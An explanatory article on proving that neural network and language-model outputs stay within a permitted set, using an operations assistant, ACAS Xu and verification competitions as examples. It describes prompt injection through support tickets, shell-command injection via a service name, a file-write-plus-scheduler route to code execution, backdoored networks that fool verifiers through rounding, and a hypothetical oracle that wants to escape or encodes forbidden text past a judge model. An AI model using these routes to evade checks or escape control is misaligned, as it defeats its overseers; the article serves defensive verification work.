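# Provable limits on neural network outputs, and what probabilistic guarantees deliver

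## Neural networks, specifications and proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to conventional programs for decades. A younger branch applies it to neural networks, the trained functions inside image classifiers, vehicle controllers and chatbots. Researchers in this branch have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers of the latest round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), write that verification has succeeded for conventionally designed systems but is still an open problem for neural networks.

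If someone proves that a system's outputs always stay inside a permitted set, the system cannot cause any harm that requires an output outside that set, whatever the network has learned and whoever is trying to misuse it. This makes such proofs attractive for AI safety. A weaker proof, showing only that outputs outside the set are rare, may be easier to obtain.

### Networks as functions

A neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) writes such a layer as ReLU(Ax + B), where x is the layer's input, A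 holds the weights and B the constants. Training sets the weights and constants, and once it stops, the network is a fixed function of its input.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, the units that each compute one number:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

For the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the first neuron gives 0.7, the second gives 0, and the output y is 0.7. The network computes the distance between its two inputs. Anyone can see this from a handful of weights, but nobody can read billions of weights this way, so working out what a large network might output requires a systematic method.

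A large language model is a network that works on text. Nearly all current ones use the transformer design, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes transformers as deep feed-forward networks with an attention mechanism, which lets the calculation at one position in the text use information from other positions. Before the network runs, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) formally defines a language model as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over tokens. The network's output is therefore a list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next.

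A further step turns that list into text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model has a vocabulary of four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The network gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Before the softmax, the scores are divided by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the probability of a denial rises to 0.079, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.001.

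In exact arithmetic, the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, because any power of e is positive. Some samplers discard all but the most likely tokens, and a greedy sampler always picks the single most likely one. Without such a cut-off, no text is impossible for a language model.

### From text to action

A language model's text becomes an action only when a program parses it, that is, reads it for a structure the program can act on. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, the output may be a tool call, a short record that names either the order-lookup tool and an order number or the escalation tool and a reason. The two records differ by a few tokens, but the parser turns them into different business decisions. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software, each tool has a name and a schema listing its expected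 inputs. The model's output determines which tool runs and with what inputs.

A company that runs online services might use a language model as an operations assistant. Software places each customer's support ticket in the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next token. The assistant may then read a log, restart a service from a fixed list, or send a text reply. If a customer writes that invoices no longer load, the model might first output a request for the billing service's log. Software fetches the log, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. The model might then output a request to restart the billing service, and after that a reply to the customer.

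Anyone can write a ticket, including an attacker, who might add a paragraph that poses as an order from the company's engineers. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted there, according to a post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The company therefore has to allow for the model producing nearly any output at some point. It wants the assistant never to run a program that the assistant or an attacker has chosen.

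### Arbitrary code execution

Arbitrary code execution occurs when a system runs whatever program someone or something chooses. In security work, the program normally comes from an attacker. With an AI system, it could also come from the model, whose output might contain a program that no person asked for.

The usual cause is software that treats text as data in one place and as code in another. MITRE's *CWE-94*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a script that adds up a list of numbers typed by the user. The script converts the text to a list with a Python function that evaluates any expression it receives, so a user who types an expression that calls the operating system can delete every file in the current directory. The fix is to convert each item to an integer and reject anything that is not one.

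The operations assistant could fail in the same way, even though none of its three actions sounds like running a program. Suppose the restart tool pastes the service name into a command line and passes that line to the operating system's shell. If an output contains the billing service's name followed by a semicolon and a second command, the shell restarts the service and then runs the second command, whatever it is.

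Real systems have had flaws of this type. MITRE's examples include a mathematics component in a language-model framework that translated user input into a Python expression and executed it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduces *LiLCVE*, a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in software built around language models. The paper also cites a 2025 security advisory about remote code execution (running code over a network) in vLLM, a program for running language models. The flaw was in the tool-call parser, which reads the model's output. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency warns that arbitrary code execution can easily arise where such systems run logic or code that users provide, and treats the resulting vulnerabilities as high in severity.

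Some systems are designed to execute code. A coding agent with a shell tool can run any command, and the protocol's maintainers say that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestrained shell access leak data. The operations assistant neither has nor needs such a tool, so the company's wish is reasonable.

Security engineers single out this event because it leads to other attacks. According to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, attackers often combine running malicious code with techniques from every other category, such as exploring a network or stealing data. This works because a running program can do whatever its account is allowed to do. Injected code can reach resources that the attacker could not reach directly, sometimes controls the authentication step, and often leaves no record in the logs. An attacker who cannot run code is limited to the assistant's three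 permitted actions, but code injected on the assistant's server might copy the customer database or rewrite the software that enforces that limit.

### Testing and proof

The company could try to check its wish by testing. Its engineers would write thousands of hostile tickets, run the assistant on each, and look for an output that causes trouble. Any such output is worth finding, but, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, a test checks one specific input and leaves the other admissible inputs unexamined. For text, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings of just twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ tests.

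Sampling creates a second gap. Each test of a language model covers one input and one random draw, so a ticket that passes once can fail later. In the toy case above, the model denies the request with a probability of about 1.9%. Thirty runs on the same text would, more often than not, produce no denials. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but Hydari and Iqbal add that small numerical differences in a deployed service can still change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

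A proof covers every input in a stated set. If both inputs to the earlier small network can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many pairs, so testing cannot cover them all. But a short proof shows that y never exceeds 1. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are negatives of each other, so at most one is positive, and at most one neuron outputs a number above zero. The inputs differ by at most 1, so that number cannot exceed 1, and neither can y.

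Proving something about a network's outputs requires a specification, which states precisely which outputs are permitted for which inputs. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues run, a specification consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and a tool must show that every input meeting the first leads to an output meeting the second. The most studied property is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same class to every image within a small fixed distance ε of a particular image that it classifies correctly. In practice, a verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the input condition but leads to an output that breaks the output condition. The property is false if the tool finds one and proved if the tool can show that none exists.

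Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust the tool. A method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Definitions differ on false alarms, or bogus counterexamples. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats them as a failure of soundness, while *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats them as a failure of completeness. Under both definitions, a sound method never certifies a false property, which is the point that matters most for safety.

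A method can be sound without being complete. Suppose a tool bounds y in the small network by finding the largest value of each neuron separately and adding the results. Each neuron can reach 1, so the tool concludes that y is at most 2, which is true, and the tool is sound. In fact y is at most 1, because the two neurons are never positive together. The tool's calculation ignores this, so it can only return "unknown" when asked whether y is at most 1. Such a tool is often much faster than a complete one, but it fails to prove some things that are true.

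The competition's scoring reflects how much worse the field considers a wrong verdict than an inconclusive one. A correct verdict earns a tool 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150, which cancels fifteen correct ones. Even a sound proof applies only to the network as the prover modeled it, which may differ from the network as deployed. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round as they run the network, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the two can disagree very close to the boundary of a property.

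A first specification for the operations assistant might require that, whatever text the tickets and logs contain, every output is a request to read a log, a request to restart a service on the list, or a reply that other software only displays. This is narrower than "the assistant does no harm" and much easier to state precisely. Can anyone prove that a real system meets this specification, and also that it never runs a program chosen by itself or an attacker? If the best available proof shows only that violations are rare, is that enough for an assistant that handles tickets all day, including some from people who want it to fail?

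## What it means to restrict outputs to a permitted set

The specification for the operations assistant is one instance of a general claim. Let f be the function that a network, or a larger system containing one, computes. Let X be a stated set of inputs and R the permitted set of outputs. The claim is then:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in R.

For the small network in the previous section, X is the set of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and R is the interval from 0 to 1. For the operations assistant, X contains every text that fits in the model's context, and R contains all outputs of the three permitted kinds. A language model's output also depends on a random draw r, so the claim about the assistant must be that f(x, r) lies in R for every x in X and every possible r. A proof of such a claim is a worst-case guarantee because it allows no exceptions.

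The claim gets stronger as X grows and as R shrinks. If R contains every possible output, the claim is true of any system and therefore useless.

Some familiar properties of AI systems resemble an output restriction but do not imply one. Local robustness has the same form, but X is only a tiny neighbourhood of one input and R is a single class, so a proof does not cover the network's behaviour outside that neighbourhood. A system can also keep all its outputs in a permitted set without being robust. For example, an aircraft controller with five permitted outputs might switch from "turn left" to "turn right" after a minute change in a sensor reading.

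Accuracy is an average over test cases, so a network that is right 99.9% of the time may still produce a forbidden output in the remaining 0.1%. A network can also stay within its permitted set and be useless, as a collision-avoidance controller would be if it always advised the pilot to do nothing.

Refusal training, which teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, makes some outputs less probable but not impossible. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks safety methods by the scenarios their guarantees cover. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system, covers only the inputs they try. Alignment training covers at most a stated distribution of inputs. A proof about the software around the model can cover every action the model might request. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safe behaviour in a model's text does not transfer to its tool calls, and counts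 219 cases of this gap that persisted even under prompts that reinforced the safety rules. It also cautions that a low count of forbidden calls may only reflect a model's reluctance to use tools. Under neutral prompts, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek.

### From a restriction to safety

A proof that outputs stay in R does not by itself show that a system is safe. The argument needs three premises:

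1. For every x in X, f(x) lies in R.
2. No output in R can cause the harm in the system that receives it.
3. The deployed system is the one that the proof describes, and its inputs all lie in X.

If all three hold, the deployed system cannot cause the harm through its outputs. But mathematics can establish only the claim about f. Whether R is harmless depends on the receiving system, and whether the proof describes the deployed system depends on how that system is engineered.

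The restart tool that pastes a service name into a command line shows how easy it is to define R too broadly. Suppose the company defines R to include any restart request with some text in the name field. Even with a correct proof that outputs stay in R, the network could then output a request whose name field contains a semicolon and a second command, and the shell would run that command. If R instead includes only requests that name a service on the company's list, and no name on the list contains a command, a proof that outputs stay in R rules out this attack.

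A deployed network can also differ from the one in the proof in less visible ways. Rounding makes results depend on the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downward, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used this effect to build networks with hidden backdoors that respond to the order and precision of a particular machine's calculations. The idealised network behaves well and a verifier certifies it, but the deployed one can misclassify most inputs. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Ordinary rounding differences are usually small, so this result matters most where an attacker can shape the network and knows its hardware.

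Moon and Varshney list three ways their guarantee could fail in deployment, which correspond to the premises. The proof may not go through, in which case the proof tool reports it. Some real effect may bypass the interface that the proof models. Or the formal policy may not capture what its writers wanted to prevent. No tool warns of the last two, so people have to look for them.

### What the receiving system does with an output

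Whether a permitted set excludes arbitrary code execution depends on the program or person at the other end.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a favourable case for restricting outputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the system's networks as choosing one of five advisories: do nothing, turn weakly left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or turn strongly left or right at 3 degrees a second. The receiver only needs to look up which of the five it received. None of them contains a program or a place to put one, so restricting outputs to these advisories excludes code execution.

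A chess move is nearly as simple. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes the format that chess engines use to communicate, in which a move consists of a starting square and an ending square, such as e2e4. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of different squares, and pawn promotions add a letter for the new piece. If the receiving program checks that the text has this form and then moves a piece, the text cannot cause code execution. This holds even for bad or illegal moves, because it comes from the form of the text. A program that accepts text of any length without checking that it is a move has a much larger set of possible inputs.

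Whether restricting database queries to R excludes code execution depends on how much of the query the model writes. If R contains only a query that looks up an order, with a slot that accepts only a whole number, the model can only choose which row to select, so the restriction excludes code execution. If R contains every valid query, the restriction may not exclude it, because some database systems offer commands that start operating-system programs, usually for privileged accounts. A proof would have to establish that the model's account cannot use those commands, and even then a permitted query might delete every order.

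When the output is a shell command, the restriction excludes nothing. Every element of R is a program, so even if all outputs are proven to be valid shell commands, the event the company wants to prevent can still happen. Permitting only certain command names helps less than one might expect, because many standard utilities can launch other programs through their options. Moon and Varshney observe that when an interface includes a general shell action, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that action.

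Free text for a person to read is harder to classify. If the display software treats the text purely as characters, no computer runs it when it arrives, but if the software interprets it as a web page, a script inside it might run in the reader's browser. A reader can also always copy a command from a reply and run it, which restricting the software cannot prevent. Persuasion raises further problems, which a later section covers.

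### Permitted actions that combine

Engineers now give the operations assistant a fourth action, writing a text file to a shared folder, so that it can leave notes for the night shift. The tool checks the file's name and size and stores the contents without running them. This action by itself is as harmless as a reply.

Years ago, someone set up a scheduler that runs every file in the same folder once an hour, so that staff could drop in maintenance scripts. An attacker submits a ticket with an injected instruction, the assistant writes a "note" that contains a program, and the scheduler runs it within an hour. The attacker has achieved arbitrary code execution even though every output was in R and both the file tool and the scheduler worked as intended.

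According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), early versions of its AI coding tool Kiro did not adequately restrict file writes, so crafted instructions could make it write files to a location whose contents run automatically when someone opens a folder.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves the general point in a few lines. Suppose a system acquires a forbidden ability q whenever it has both p₁ and p₂. A system with only p₁ or only p₂ is safe, but a system with both is not. In the example, p₁ is the ability to write to the folder and p₂ is the hourly run. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, concludes that checking components one at a time gives no formal guarantee about the whole, while acknowledging that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. Spera also examined 900 multi-tool task records from public benchmarks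 and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, but the figure suggests that the structure behind the problem is common.

Actions that are each permitted can combine to cause harm. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing a permission check at every step. *Mind the GAP* cites an attack that combined individually benign tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%.

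In the scheduler case, the harmlessness premise fails. The engineers considered only what the file tool would do with an output, but the receiving system was the tool, the folder and the scheduler together. To repair the argument, they need a property of whole sequences. Let s₀ be the system's initial state, including the contents of its folders. Each action by the assistant or outside event, such as the clock reaching the hour, moves the system to a new state. The engineers must show that no sequence of permitted actions and outside events starting from s₀ leads to a step in which the computer runs a program taken from the assistant's output.

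*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) likewise treats the full trace of calls, arguments, observations and intermediate state as the thing to secure. Moon and Varshney express their policies as conditions on the state before an action, the action, the event it produces, and the state afterwards. The software can then permit or reject the same file write depending on where the file would go and what else has happened. For the assistant, a proof attempt that left out the scheduler would succeed and mislead the engineers. If they included the scheduler, the attempt would fail at the first write to the shared folder, and they could then give the notes a separate folder.

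Restricting each output to a small permitted set doesn't guarantee that a sequence of outputs is safe. Early research on ACAS Xu mostly proved properties of a single run of a network, for example that it advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead asked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They started from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, they found collisions in which every output was one of the five permitted advisories. The networks came from an early prototype, and the method could guarantee safety for a simplified version of the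 system under tighter limits on the aircraft's speed.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

Before language models had tools, some researchers hoped to make a powerful AI safe by letting it only answer questions, and they called such a system an oracle. An oracle's answers can still influence people. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the worst-case assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would lead to its escape.

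Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list L of allowed answers, which its designers have vetted so that none would lead to an escape. L is therefore a permitted set. At the extreme, the oracle answers one question with yes or no. For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that. This is an early attempt to gain safety by shrinking R. Nobody needs to understand the oracle's reasoning, but someone must judge which answers are dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that escape through a yes or no is "highly unlikely" is also an unproven judgement about people.

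The composition problem also applies to permitted sets, because a list L may contain only safe answers while L × L, the set of pairs of answers, contains an unsafe one. Suppose that any 5-bit message is safe, and that a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If people ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, each might supply half of a dangerous message. They therefore require that people check and reward each answer before asking the next question, and that the oracle's only goal be the reward for its current answer. Restricting outputs was meant to make such conditions on the oracle's training and goals unnecessary.

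Without such conditions, limiting the size of each output does little to limit what a system can convey over time. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a short program. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that two permitted outputs are enough to convey any forbidden text one bit at a time, if the model can follow an encoding and the recipient knows how to decode it.

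Small outputs can also do harm directly, without any hidden message. Wrongly answering "yes" when asked whether a reactor is ready to start is dangerous. A prediction can alter what it predicts. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that naming a stock as the likely winner may lead investors to bid up its price. The operations assistant could keep the billing service offline by restarting it every minute, using only permitted requests.

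### Why the permitted set cannot be "all harmless programs"

A short list of actions is restrictive, so the company might prefer a broader specification that lets the assistant output any harmless program. To enforce this, the company would need a checker, a program that labels each output as permitted or not, but no checker can label all programs correctly.

No checker can always tell whether a program would ever delete the customer database. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and build a program Q that simulates P in isolation, so that nothing P does affects the outside world, and deletes the database if the simulation finishes. Q deletes the database exactly when P finishes, so running the checker on Q would determine whether P finishes. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

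Rice's theorem (1953) extends the argument to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Such properties are undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this to language models. If a model can produce any finite string, a checker can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, a checker that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones.

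The result does not rule out proving particular programs harmless, which people do routinely. Real models have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a complete table of correct verdicts exists in principle. For an undecidable policy, however, no algorithm can produce that table for every length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to bounded outputs, but they cite malware detection as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour remains hard in practice. Amer and colleagues add that the theorem sets no minimum on a checker's average error. A checker may be right on almost all ordinary outputs, but that accuracy may not hold when an attacker chooses the program.

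A common response is to have a second language model judge the outputs of the first. The software can guarantee that only outputs the judging model approves get through, but then R is whatever that model approves, including its mistakes. The claim that outputs stay in R becomes trivially true, and safety depends entirely on the premise that R is harmless, for which there is no proof. Amer and colleagues point out that a checker built from a language model faces the same limit as any other. Glukhov and colleagues add that a model that can encode its output may turn forbidden content into text that the judging model approves and the recipient can decode.

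A conservative allow-list avoids undecidability by defining R through the form of an output. Checking whether a restart request contains one of twelve service names takes a few comparisons and doesn't require predicting what any program will do. Someone must still establish that the listed actions are harmless in the system that receives them, but engineers can examine a dozen known actions individually and in combination. Typed actions, in which software accepts only records with fixed fields, make such lists practical. A later section discusses them.

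Restricting outputs to a permitted set makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant whose outputs must fit approved templates, such as a meeting request with slots for the sender, date and topic. The designers can vet every template in advance, but they also exclude many safe messages. If the inputs must fit templates too and the model's responses are deterministic, a lookup table could replace the model.

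For example, the operations assistant might write a three-line script that compresses old logs before a disk fills up. The script is harmless and would prevent an outage, but the allow-list blocks it because nobody anticipated it. Amer and colleagues argue that designers should count such exclusions as possible harms, since a blocked output may be the warning or remedy that someone needed. The company can add a "compress old logs" action once its engineers have checked it against the other four actions and everything else that uses the same files.

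## Proving a restriction from the network's weights

Once the company has chosen a permitted set, it needs a proof that the network's outputs stay inside it. One way to seek a proof is to work from the network's weights. Training has fixed them, so the output for any given input can be calculated, but it is difficult to do this for every allowed input at once.

### Bounding a small network

A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, is enough to show the main methods:

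h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the permitted set is every output up to 2. The inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 give h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 2, so no smaller limit could hold. It remains to check whether any other pair of inputs gives an output above 2.

Interval propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference x₁ − x₂. The ReLU turns each range into 0 to 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second. Both neurons receive the same x₂, but interval propagation treats their ranges as independent.

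LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, say such bounds take little computation but are typically loose. Their tool still computes them first, to identify the stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input range lies entirely above zero, so that it passes every value through unchanged, or entirely below zero, so that it always outputs zero. The tool can treat stable neurons exactly and needs an approximation only for unstable ones, whose input can have either sign. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

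A linear relaxation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because x₂ now cancels. In a deeper network, the tool starts from the output and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Researchers call this method CROWN or DeepPoly.

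The lower line for the ReLU can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below it. In the example, setting α to 1 for both neurons proves y ≥ −2, setting it to ½ proves y ≥ −1, and setting it to 0 proves y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Every α in the range gives a true bound, so the result is still valid if the search stops too early, though the bound is loose.

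### Splitting into cases

The bounds of 4 and 3 are too loose to prove that y stays within 2. Branch and bound proves this by dividing the problem into cases and bounding y in each one.

When the first neuron is inactive, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and h₁ is exactly 0. The line above the second neuron then gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. When the first neuron is active, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the line above the second neuron only gives y ≤ 3, so the tool splits again. If both neurons are active, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2.

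The two neurons have four combinations of states, but the proof needed only three cases. Whether a proof is feasible for a larger network depends on such savings, because n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Proving a case before fixing the state of every unstable neuron covers all the combinations in that case.

A tool can also split the inputs by cutting the square of possible pairs into smaller boxes. This works well when there are few inputs, and a later section uses it to measure how much of an input set breaks a property. In the example, it can prove y ≤ 2.01, but with these relaxations it cannot prove y ≤ 2 using finitely many boxes. This is because the second neuron changes state at the corner where both inputs are 1, and the upper bound for any box containing that corner stays slightly above 2.

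Constraint solving turns the question round and looks for an input that breaks the limit. Write z₁ for x₁ + x₂ and introduce a switch a that is either 0 or 1. Four inequalities then describe the first neuron exactly:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ 2a, h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a).

With a = 1 they force h₁ to equal z₁, and with a = 0 they force h₁ to be 0. A solver takes these inequalities, the matching ones for h₂ and the condition y > 2, and searches for values that satisfy them all. If it shows that none exist, it has proved y ≤ 2. If the solver lets the switch a take fractional values, adding the last two inequalities for h₁ gives h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2, the same line as before. Branching on the switch then recovers the separate cases.

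### ACAS Xu and the worst case

The first widely known proofs about a realistic network came from constraint solving. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a candidate solution temporarily break some of the ReLU equations, repairs them one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

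The method was tested on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the state of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the result is always one of the five, whatever the weights are. Proving stronger specifications, which link the advisory to the situation, requires analysing the weights.

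Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The annual competition now uses 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. If someone supplies the right list of active neurons, checking that it leads to a violation is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that finds violations in every network. A benchmark in the 2026 competition shows the source of this difficulty by turning 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three parts,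 as in "a or not b or c".

The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "a or not b or c", a neuron computing ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other neurons detect any input strictly between 0 and 1. An input that makes all these neurons output 0 exists exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do this.

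### What current tools can prove

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It scored 2,344 points out of 2,400 and settled 3,164 queries, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had also ranked it first, among seven entrants rather than the thirteen of 2026. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, came second with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, and it received no penalties for wrong verdicts.

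SuperSimple, an entrant designed as a minimal baseline, looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, but never splits into cases. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu, which gives a rough measure of what splitting adds.

The table compares six of the benchmarks. It counts a query as settled if α,β-CROWN either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Settled |
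|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet the winning tool settled every VGG-16 query. Those queries concern small changes to an image's pixels, in some cases to a single pixel. When an input can change only slightly, most neurons keep the same state, and a tool can treat them exactly however many there are. The transformers have only two or three layers, but their attention mechanism is harder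 to bound than a ReLU.

The two results are not a controlled comparison. The eighteen VGG-16 queries shared six hours, about twenty minutes each, while each transformer query had 100 seconds. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the images that a simple linear method could verify, leaving the harder queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence that the proofs are correct. The designers had also removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound tool. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

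Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same outputs with more unstable neurons. This doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove when it does.

The type of property also matters. Each image query above covers a small neighbourhood of one picture. Another benchmark, cersyve, checks whether a safety certificate for a control system holds at every state within stated bounds. The winner settled all twelve cersyve queries, but those systems have only two to six state variables. A similar query about every possible image would cover a far larger set, and someone would first have to define the correct output for each image.

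Verification tools also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 penalties for NeuralSAT, for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples, and one for α,β-CROWN. A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed counterexample, which can be checked easily by running the network on it. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output their proofs. A small, separate program could then check each proof, which would remove the large verifier from the trusted base, the set of things that must work as assumed for a proof to hold for the deployed system.

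### Proofs about real numbers and machines that round

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use rounded arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can break a property of the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), a common replacement for S-shaped sigmoid functions that takes less computing. Over the real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994, so a correct mathematical proof that the function never decreases does not hold for the program.

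Attackers can look for such gaps. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that a network misclassifies even though a verifier had declared it robust for those inputs. In the work of Szász and colleagues, described earlier, the attacker designs the network to exploit the same weakness. Rounding also affects the verifier, which computes its bounds on the same kind of hardware. LeCates and Wu state that Luna, like other leading tools, is sound only if one ignores its own rounding errors. PyRAT accounts for its rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

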